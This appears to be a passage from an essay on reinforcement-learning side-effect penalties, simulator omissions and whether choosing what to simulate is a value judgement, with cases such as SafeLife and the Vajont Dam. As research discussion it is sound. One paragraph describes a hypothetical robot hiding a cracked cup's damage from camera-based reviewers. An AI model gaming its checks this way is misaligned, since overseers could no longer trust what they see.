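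The reachability penalty without discounting gives this result directly. In this version, R is 1 for any state the robot can reach and 0 for the rest. The robot can be in any of P places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 2P states. Breaking the vase puts P of them out of reach, so the average reduction is one half and b is β/2. The robot therefore takes the long path once β exceeds 4. If the vase has no variable, there are only P states, the robot can reach all of them by either path, and the penalty is zero for every β. Attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks bonus fail in the same way, since no auxiliary or future task can involve a vase that has no variable.

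Side-effect penalties can therefore detect changes in quantities that the simulator models and the reward does not score, but not in quantities that the simulator leaves out. Any objective computed in a simulator has this limit, but it is easy to forget when a penalty is meant to cover side effects in general.

The penalties also miss many unscored quantities. They compare what the agent can do afterwards, so they detect a harm only if it leaves a lasting trace in the simulated state. Kicks hard enough to break a soccer robot's knee gears left no such trace in simulation, so a reachability penalty would have been close to zero. The penalty works even worse for the car that stopped on the ramp. Once the car has stopped, staying there matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty gives it no reason to move, even though people are stuck behind it.

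Side-effect penalties could help with slow quantities that only move in one direction. Suppose a simulator tracks 1,000 levels of tyre wear, and gentle driving uses up one level per trip while hard driving uses up two. Hard driving puts twice as many states out of reach, and a reachability penalty reflects this immediately, before the tyre fails. An undiscounted reachability penalty would not count motor heat, because the motor cools down again.

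### Does caution protect what the simulator omits?

One reply is that a broadly cautious agent may also spare things that nobody modelled. A robot that avoids jostling a shelf of simulated books also protects the ornaments that the simulator leaves out. SafeLife offers some support for this, because penalizing changes in the agent's ability to influence a single number protected many green cells, even though one number can't record the position of every cell. Turner and colleagues suspect that most large disruptions reduce the agent's ability to pursue a wide range of goals, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any one of them would reveal the disruption.

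The network computed its number from a screen that showed the green cells. A stronger test would hide some objects from both the agent and the penalty, then measure the damage to them. Without such a test, it is hard to know how often penalizing changes to modelled objects also protects unmodelled ones.

Caution about simulated things can also increase harm that the simulator leaves out. In the vase example, the short path takes four steps and the long path takes six. Suppose that each step counts as a loss of 1, that the vase is worth 5 to its owner, and that each footstep also disturbs a child asleep in the room below, a further loss of 2. The total loss is then 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 on the short path and 6 + 12 = 18 on the long one, so a penalty that saves the vase makes the overall result slightly worse. In SafeLife, the cautious agent needed about 780 steps per episode on the boards with more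 green cells, compared with 472 for the agent without a penalty, although its episodes were a third shorter near spawners. A walking robot that took the extra steps would make more noise and wear out sooner, and a penalty on changes to the board would count neither effect.

Doing nothing is the only kind of caution that reliably protects quantities the simulator leaves out. Agents often end up doing nothing when the penalty weight λ is too high. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, finishing the task earns a reward of 1 but ends the agent's ability to do anything else, which incurs a penalty of λ. The net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ exceeds 1.

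### Computing the penalty after deployment

A second reply is that the penalty doesn't have to come from the simulator. A robot with a camera can see a real vase even if it was trained in a simulator without vases, and it could keep computing the penalty after deployment.

This would help with anything the robot can sense. But the robot also has to predict that its next action will break the vase, and the gridworld agents learned the effects of their actions by trial and error. Turner and colleagues' agent acted at random for its first 4,000 episodes. A robot that explored a real living room this way would do much of the damage the penalty is supposed to prevent.

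The baseline is another problem, because a robot can observe what happened but not what would have happened if it had stood still. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict this. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead used the agent's own experience of standing still, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never stood still. This worked about as well on their small boards, but the assumption would often be wrong in a home with children and pets.

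*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ. It extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions, adjusts λ while the agent operates, and gives statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right value before deployment. But a guarantee about a rate still allows some failures. At a rate of 1 per cent, a robot that carries out 10,000 tasks can break 100 vases. Someone or something also has to report the bad outcomes, and a neighbour's lost sleep may never be recorded.

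If the simulator in the vase example leaves out the vase, the penalty for breaking it is zero for any value of λ. A higher λ could at most discourage other actions until the robot does very little.

Turner and colleagues see the penalty as one part of a longer process in which designers watch the agent, notice mistakes and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to keep the first mistakes small enough to correct. It does nothing to limit the first mistake involving a quantity the simulator leaves out, so designers have to rely mostly on noticing such mistakes.

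### Penalizing uncertainty about the model

A third possibility is to make the agent avoid situations in which its simulator may be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues review two existing methods for dealing with uncertainty about the objective. Inverse reward design considers other reward functions that would have fitted the training environment equally well, then chooses cautiously among them. This helps when the agent meets something new, but it makes the agent avoid good novelties as well as bad ones. Quantilization picks at random from the best few per cent of actions, so it will still sometimes pick a harmful one. Krakovna and colleagues also note that methods which penalize risk protect the agent from low rewards but do not protect a vase that the reward ignores.

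Uncertainty about the simulator is harder to measure. An engineer could train five models of the same room and penalize actions on which their predictions disagree. If all five leave out the vase, their predictions for the short path match exactly, and the penalty is zero. Disagreement between models is a sign of error in something they all represent, so the penalty would probably detect a badly estimated floor friction.

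The engineer could instead assume that the simulator always leaves out some fragile things. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an unmodelled object on the short path, and breaking it carries a penalty of 30. The expected loss is 3, which is more than the loss from taking two extra steps, so the robot should go round. But this only works if the engineer knows which path is risky. If every step carries the same small risk, the long path looks more dangerous than the short one. The robot therefore needs an estimate of where its simulator is likely to be wrong.

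### Learning where the simulator is wrong

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a way to get such estimates. A blind spot is a region where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment doesn't match the real world. The method starts with a policy trained in a simulator and collects a limited amount of feedback from an oracle, a person or program that knows what the agent should do in the real world. From this feedback it learns to predict the probability that each simulated state is a blind spot.

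The paper compares three kinds of feedback. The oracle can judge the agent's action in randomly chosen situations, correct the agent while it works, or demonstrate the task. Corrections show whether an action is acceptable. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because they show only that the agent would have acted differently, which may not matter. For example, a person who walks around the left side of a table may not consider the right side dangerous. Corrections and demonstrations also come from whole runs, so the situations they cover are related to each other and aren't a representative sample.

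Blind spots can also be rare, which limits how much the method can learn from a small amount of feedback. If an action causes harm in one trip out of 100, a person who watches 50 trips has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no harm.

How much the map can help depends on what the simulator already distinguishes. Suppose ten houses look identical in the simulator, but three of them have a vase worth 10 on the short path. The robot cannot use any simulated variable to tell which three, so the map can only give each house a 30 per cent risk.

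| What the robot does | Steps | Vases broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path everywhere | 40 | 3 | 70 |
| Long path everywhere, because of the map | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Long path only where it sees a vase | 46 | 0 | 46 |

Here the map saves all three vases, but the robot takes 14 unnecessary steps. To do better, it would need to recognize a vase by sight or ask someone before taking the short path.

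Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects to the limited fidelity of an agent's model. They argue that every model is incomplete, whether handwritten or learned, so a better simulator will reduce side effects but not eliminate them. The agent therefore also has to learn to recognize side effects. The feedback it learns from can be about the conditions that lead to a side effect, as in the puddle example, rather than the side effect itself. Their article compares existing methods rather than proposing one, so it has no overall success rate to compare with SafeLife's.

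Both approaches add information that the simulator lacked, which general penalties don't. But a person has to notice the harm at least a few times and tell the agent about it.

### General penalties and named costs

Designers can also penalize a specific harm only if someone notices it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) argues that writing out every safety constraint by hand is laborious, brittle, and unlikely to work in larger environments. A list can also fail by leaving out many small harms. For their cleaning robot, Skalse and colleagues conclude that it is safe to omit details if together they matter less than any single detail the designer includes. A designer who lists the ten worst kinds of breakage and ignores a hundred minor ones may not meet that condition.

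Named penalties also need weights. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that if rewards have no upper limit, an agent may always find one large enough to make breaking a rule worthwhile. The paper therefore scores violations and rewards separately. The agent first selects the actions that score best on expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of these. This removes the need for a weight, but it could make the agent give up a large reward to avoid a tiny extra risk of a violation.

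The same work rejects setting the reward to zero after a violation, partly because this would raise a negative reward. In the vase example, the robot's short path would score 0 instead of −4, so it would break the vase every time.

A penalty for a named violation can also make an agent give up on its task, as happened to the racing agents that parked and the aibo that stood still. *RLVP* (2026) tested an extreme case, penalizing violations without rewarding results, and the agent's success rate fell to zero in every training run. The paper recommends penalizing only harmful actions, never failures to act, and adding a small reward for doing the right thing instead.

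A general penalty saves the designer from listing each side effect to penalize, but the designer still has to choose a baseline, a measure and a weight, and the baseline requires a prediction of what would happen without the agent. Calculating the penalty can also take a lot of computation. Twenty objects that can each be intact or broken, together with 100 positions for the robot, give about 105 million states. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, about 11 quadrillion in all, whereas penalizing each object by name would take twenty terms. Attainable utility preservation needs much less computation. In SafeLife, it took about 8 hours per run on a graphics processor, compared with 6 without the penalty.

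Even when it works, a general penalty doesn't account for how much things are worth. Suppose a room contains a cheap cup and a valuable vase, and each can be intact or broken. Breaking either one makes half of the states unreachable, so the reachability penalty is the same for both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people could supply through feedback. That would distinguish the vase from the cup, but people would again have to do much of the work that a named list requires.

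SafeLife forbids training agents with a penalty on green cells, because this would make the test trivial and reveal nothing about side effects in general. An engineer with a real robot has no reason to follow that rule. If the robot keeps breaking vases, the obvious remedy is to penalize breaking vases. A general penalty is most useful for changes that nobody has thought of yet.

DamageSim and a general side-effect penalty can work together. Someone has to choose DamageSim's thresholds for each kind of household object, but once its health values are part of the simulated state, a broken glass differs from an intact one, and the penalty can discourage breaking the glass without a separate term for glasses.

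## Whether choosing what to simulate is a value judgement

Engineers who set DamageSim's parameters by hand have to decide how much a broken glass matters. Engineers make a similar but less obvious decision when they choose a simulator in which glasses can't break. An optimizer gives no weight to a quantity that is missing from its simulator, so by choosing what the simulator contains, designers determine which things are given weight during training.

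This conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, which is mostly wrong, omissions show what the designers valued, so anyone could learn what they cared about by studying the simulator's variables. On the weak reading, leaving a quantity out has the same effect as valuing it at zero, whatever the designers cared about. This reading is mostly right, but it needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can use it to criticize a designer.

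### Why designers leave things out

Philosophers of science have discussed this question mainly in connection with climate and epidemic models. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024), give two possible explanations for a missing variable. The modellers may have thought that it had no ethical importance and no effect on anything that did, or that it belonged in a different model. Ordinary climate models, for example, leave out the economic damage of climate change because their builders expect policymakers to get that information elsewhere, not because they think the damage is unimportant.

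In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (2014), Parker describes Winsberg's argument that social values affect climate models in many small ways, and objects to part of it. The evidence often doesn't settle which physical process a group should add to its model next, and Winsberg thinks that values then decide. Parker replies that convenience may decide instead. The group may already have the computer code for one process, or understand it best, or copy a leading laboratory that included it.

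Convenience explains many of the gaps in robot simulators. *Fifty Failures a Day*, a newsletter article on robot hands, says that solving the equations of contact exactly is intractable, so MuJoCo treats surfaces as very stiff springs and lets objects sink slightly into each other. Using this shortcut doesn't show that an engineer thinks broken eggs are unimportant. The designers of the nuPlan tests couldn't model cyclists well, so they left them unable to react, and the soccer researchers presumably cared about damage to their robots' knees before any gears broke.

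Other gaps arise because an engine was built for another purpose. The programmers of Gran Turismo were making a game and had no reason to model a driver's injuries. In slides on climate modelling, Morrison (2023) discusses "representational risk", the risk that a choice about what to represent will be inadequate for a purpose and lead to harm. She says this risk grows when people use a model to answer questions it wasn't built for.

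Leaving a quantity out of a simulator is stronger evidence that the designers didn't care about it if it was easy to include. Suppose there is an even chance that a route planner's designers care about a given quantity, and that designers who don't care never include it. Fuel is easy to calculate, so designers who care include it 95 per cent of the time. If a planner has no fuel variable, the chance that its designers cared about fuel falls from 50 to about 5 per cent. Noise is hard to calculate, so designers who care include it only 10 per cent of the time. If the planner has no noise variable, the chance that they cared about noise is still about 47 per cent.

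The strong reading therefore works better for quantities that the simulator computes and the objective ignores. NAVSIM gives points for the comfort of the people in the tested car but none for not making the driver behind brake hard, although that braking would be easy to estimate. The designers may not have thought of it, but what designers think of depends partly on whom they have in mind, so the omission is at least weak evidence of whom they were thinking about.

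### The effect of an omission

The weak reading doesn't depend on the designers' reasons. Winsberg and Harvard argue that an omission still matters ethically when it results from practical obstacles, such as missing data, because modellers have other options. They can use poor data or a rough estimate, or decline to build a model whose results would be too incomplete. A rough estimate can be far better than none, as in the landing-speed example. Robot designers can also protect things by other means, as the soccer group did with rubber tiles.

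However, an optimizer is indifferent to some omitted quantities, such as the rattling panel, and doesn't work against them as if they were ranked last. The claim that omissions rank what matters therefore needs correcting. Omitted quantities are more like free goods, which people use up only if they have a use for them.

A value judgement also requires someone to decide something, so an effect alone is not enough. A designer who knows that the simulator has no sound, and still sends the robot to work above a bedroom, has decided that the work is worth the risk of noise. If the designer never thought about noise, the robot's footsteps are just as loud, but nobody has made that decision. The value judgement may therefore be the decision to use the policy rather than the choice of simulator.

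This fits the account of model quality that Parker (2020) defends in *Model Evaluation*. A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Its adequacy depends jointly on the system it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Modellers may even leave out a process they know is real, to find out how much it contributes. A physics engine without joint wear may be adequate for testing a walk that an engineer has scripted cautiously, but inadequate for training, because an optimizer will produce landings that the engineer would never script.

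Winsberg and Harvard's main example is the model that a group at Imperial College London used in March 2020 to compare policies against Covid-19. Its main outcomes were infections, hospital admissions, intensive-care use and deaths. It had no variable for lost schooling or lost economic output. It also left out income and occupation, so it couldn't show whether a policy shifted the disease onto workers who had to keep going out. In its report, the group called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time", but warned that the social and economic effects would be profound.

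The warning makes it hard to believe that the group valued those effects at zero. Winsberg and Harvard nonetheless conclude that the group treated its model's results as enough to guide policy. They say responsibility for such a gap could lie with the modellers, the politicians who consulted only one kind of expert, or both. A politician could read the warning and ask an economist, but an optimizer receives only the score, so a warning in the simulator's documentation has no effect on the policy it finds.

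### The Vajont Dam

Designers may leave something out of a simulator because it hasn't occurred to them. Cartwright and Ray (2023), in *Modelling Objectively*, argue that people whose models guide decisions have a duty of care towards anyone those decisions may affect. Other philosophers, including Winsberg and Harvard, had asked modellers to make a model's purpose clear. Cartwright and Ray think modellers must also find out what the purpose ought to be, and they use the Vajont Dam in northern Italy to show why.

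The power company SADE studied the site from the 1920s until 1943. Its engineers concentrated on the rock on either side of the future dam to find out whether the dam would stand. They did not commission an extensive geological study of the surrounding region, although local people said the mountain above the valley, Monte Toc, was prone to landslides. "Toc" was short for a dialect word meaning rotten. The chief engineer, Carlo Semenza, demanded a system of 146 equations for the dam itself, but for the geology he was content with the general rule that limestone shows its flaws on the surface.

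Cartwright and Ray take this contrast as evidence that the engineers gave less weight to the region's safety than to the dam's feasibility. The inference is reasonable, but Parker's point about expertise applies here too. Dam engineers know how to write equations for dams, so they might have treated the mountain more casually even if they worried about it as much as the dam.

In 1959, three million cubic metres of material slid into a nearby reservoir, and by the end of 1960 a crack 2.5 kilometres long had opened on Monte Toc. Semenza then asked Augusto Ghetti, a hydraulics professor in Padua, to build a scale model and find out how high the company could safely fill the reservoir below the mountain. This was the right question, but the model had two faults. Ghetti used rounded gravel in metal netting for the sliding rock, and it moved more slowly than the real rock later did. He also tested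 the two parts of the unstable slope only one at a time.

His answer was 700 metres above sea level. He urged the company to treat the figure with extreme caution, but its engineers took it at face value. The reservoir was at that level on 9 October 1963, when both parts came down together. The dam survived, and so met the standard of the original studies, but the water went over it and killed more than 2,000 people in Longarone and the surrounding villages.

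The gravel misrepresented something the model included, whereas the model left out the double slide. Cartwright and Ray find the gravel hard to judge because this kind of modelling was new. They blame Ghetti for leaving out the double slide, since he knew that the slope was in two parts and that thousands of lives depended on the answer. On this view, designers are responsible for omissions they could have discovered and have to search harder when more is at stake.

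Cartwright and Ray are reluctant to blame individuals for the early studies, because neither Italian law nor the engineering profession required a wider survey. Other teams would probably have done the same. Robotics researchers also follow standard practice, usually taking an existing engine and reward and changing what they need. A group that does this can leave out the neighbours without anyone deciding to.

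### Can the values stay in the objective?

A critic could argue that value judgements belong in the objective, and that the simulator should only describe what happens, for example when a foot lands at a certain speed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took a similar view of science in 1956, arguing that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave decision makers to weigh the consequences. This division lets two customers use the same simulator with different penalties, and lets them make a robot gentler without entering a false friction value.

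Values can still affect the choice between imperfect models of a quantity. Suppose one heat model overestimates a motor's temperature 80 per cent of the time and another does so 30 per cent of the time, and both underestimate it the rest of the time. An overestimate cuts a walk short, a loss of 1, and an underestimate burns out the motor, a loss of 5. The expected losses are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 for the first model and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 for the second, so a careful engineer picks the first. Winsberg and Harvard describe such choices and note that modellers usually make them without working out the numbers.

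Someone who agrees with Jeffrey can answer that the engineer can pass on the whole range of likely temperatures and let the objective penalize the hot ones more heavily. Winsberg doubts that this is possible for climate models, because nobody can trace how decades of earlier choices have affected the results. Parker responds that scientists can give coarser estimates, such as calling an outcome "likely" when its probability is at least about 66 per cent. Small changes to a model will rarely move an outcome between such categories.

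So Jeffrey's division mostly works for quantities that the simulator contains, but fails for those it leaves out. To penalize noise, someone first has to supply a variable or formula for it, and deciding that this is worth the trouble requires a view about whether noise matters.

Jeffrey's defenders can accept that values influence the choice of what to simulate. As Parker notes, they already accept that values influence what scientists investigate, and object only when values influence how scientists interpret the evidence. In science, this concession does little to weaken their position, because a decision maker who knows that something hasn't been studied can be careful about it. It weakens their position more when applied to a simulator, because the optimizer acts as though an unmodelled harm were known to be zero, so the choice of what to model partly determines how the robot behaves.

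### Does a physics simulator contain information about people?

A rigid-body engine has no equations for people, which makes such simulators attractive to some AI safety researchers. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, ask for more research on safe AI that doesn't rely on models of human preferences or behaviour. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video.

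One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that people can check a robot's work more reliably if it has not learned what they notice. Suppose people watch videos of a robot and reward it whenever the kitchen looks tidy. The robot may learn to turn a cracked cup so that the crack faces away from the camera. A robot trained only on simulated forces would not learn what viewers notice, so a cup that looks intact would be better evidence that the cup is intact. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge less well when students have studied past papers instead of the subject.

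They also point out that tasks which seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. By this standard, a bare physics engine contains very little information about people, but a household simulator contains a good deal. It has doors, cups and laptops because people use them, and if a task ends when the plate is on the counter, an observer can infer that someone wanted the plate there.

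A cup in a simulator suggests that cups matter to someone, but missing sound could mean either that nobody minds noise or just that nobody modelled it. An agent that tried to infer human wishes from its simulator would therefore learn least about the things the designers left out.

Designers can specify some parts of good behaviour without modelling people. A limit on knee torque or motor temperature requires only facts about gears and motors. A limit on night-time noise requires facts about sleepers, but a designer can look these up and give the robot a number, so the trained policy still contains no model of a person. Kumar and Garrabrant allow for this when they describe people turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't refer to humans.

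Harms that nobody has named are the difficulty. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people. They list side-effect measures among the research that needs no human model, but add that these measures make most sense for agents acting directly in the real world, which will probably need human models anyway. A physics simulator can keep human preferences out of the policy, but its designers then have to do all the thinking about people.

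### Who notices an omission

Designers are more likely to think of a harm when it reaches them. The cases from robotics, racing and traffic differ a good deal in how that happened:

| Harm | Who suffers it | How designers heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken gears and overheated motors | The laboratory | Repairs and shutdowns |
| Aibo's loud footsteps | Its owners | Complaints |
| Aggressive racing | Rival drivers | Test drivers and race stewards |
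| Hard braking behind a self-driving car | Other road users | No route in the tests |
| Footsteps heard in the room below | Neighbours | No route in the studies |

In the first three rows, the people harmed were the designers, their customers or testers they had invited, and the designers changed the reward. In the last two, the people harmed have no connection with the project, and the harm still goes uncounted.

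In these two cases, at least, who bore the consequences seems to explain the choice of what to model better than how hard each quantity was to calculate. Ségas and colleagues needed a thermal network to predict motor heat, whereas a basic estimate of another driver's braking takes one line of arithmetic.

This pattern appears in a handful of cases and is not a general finding. Most of the cases come from published research, which rarely covers harms that nobody noticed, so there may be many more omissions of every kind. There are also exceptions, and they show that researchers can consider outsiders if they set out to. Cao and colleagues worked on quieter robots with hospital patients in mind, apparently without a complaint to prompt them. Pan and colleagues measured the delay to drivers on the ramp, who existed only in the simulation.

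Outsiders also need more than the chance to speak. The residents near Vajont spoke up, but the engineers carried on. Cartwright and Ray attribute failures of this kind partly to the insularity of professions. Members of a profession share methods and a language, which helps them get work done, but they often don't notice what people outside it know.

### Declaring what is missing

A modest remedy is for designers to state what their simulator leaves out. In a related proposal for reinforcement learning, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, want authors to declare whether they are solving a simulator or using it as a proxy. Someone who wants the strongest possible Go player is solving a simulator, and may run a thousand copies of it or return to any earlier position. Someone who uses a simulator to study how a program would learn in the real world should avoid both, because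 neither is possible there.

Vandergrift and colleagues define a simulator as software in which actions are free of consequences, and they show how the usual way of scoring results can also hide harm. For example, a program that learns to dose chemicals while running a water treatment plant may damage the plant with some of its experiments. Researchers commonly pause the learning, test the current policy without experiments and report that score, which leaves out the damage. When the simulator is a proxy, Vandergrift and colleagues recommend counting the rewards earned during learning instead.

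They exclude sim-to-real transfer because, they argue, everyone working on it understands what the simulator is for. That is true of the soccer robots and aibo, but their simulators still left out gear damage and sound, so stating a simulator's purpose doesn't tell readers what is missing from it.

Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, draws a distinction that bears more directly on side effects. A "digital twin" is a close replica of a real system, and engineers deploy the policy they train in it. A "vibe simulator" is a rough imitation that engineers use to find faults in the training procedure, before discarding the policy and training another on real data. Jiang recalls suggesting a simulator for a wireless network to a collaborator, who objected that modelling the radio waves would be a huge project. The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, but Jiang wanted only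 a rough test. If a digital twin omits the noise a robot makes, the deployed robot may be noisy in someone's bedroom, whereas the same omission in a vibe simulator disturbs nobody because the policy never reaches a real robot.

A useful declaration would therefore list the quantities missing from the simulator that the robot's actions could affect, the people who would be harmed, and any measurements taken on the real system. For aibo, the group might write that the simulator has no sound, that they recorded footsteps close to the robot, and that nobody measured them in the room below. This would take a few lines in a paper, and a buyer could act on it.

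Such a list can never be complete. Winsberg and Harvard argue that modellers can rarely state all the reasons for their choices, but it is easier to say that sound is missing than to explain why. A harder problem is that designers can't list what hasn't occurred to them, and a truthful declaration may reassure people who ought to worry. SADE's engineers could have declared that their early studies covered only the rock supporting the dam, which would have met the standards of the time. The declaration would have helped only if it had been read by someone who knew the mountain and had the power to stop the project.
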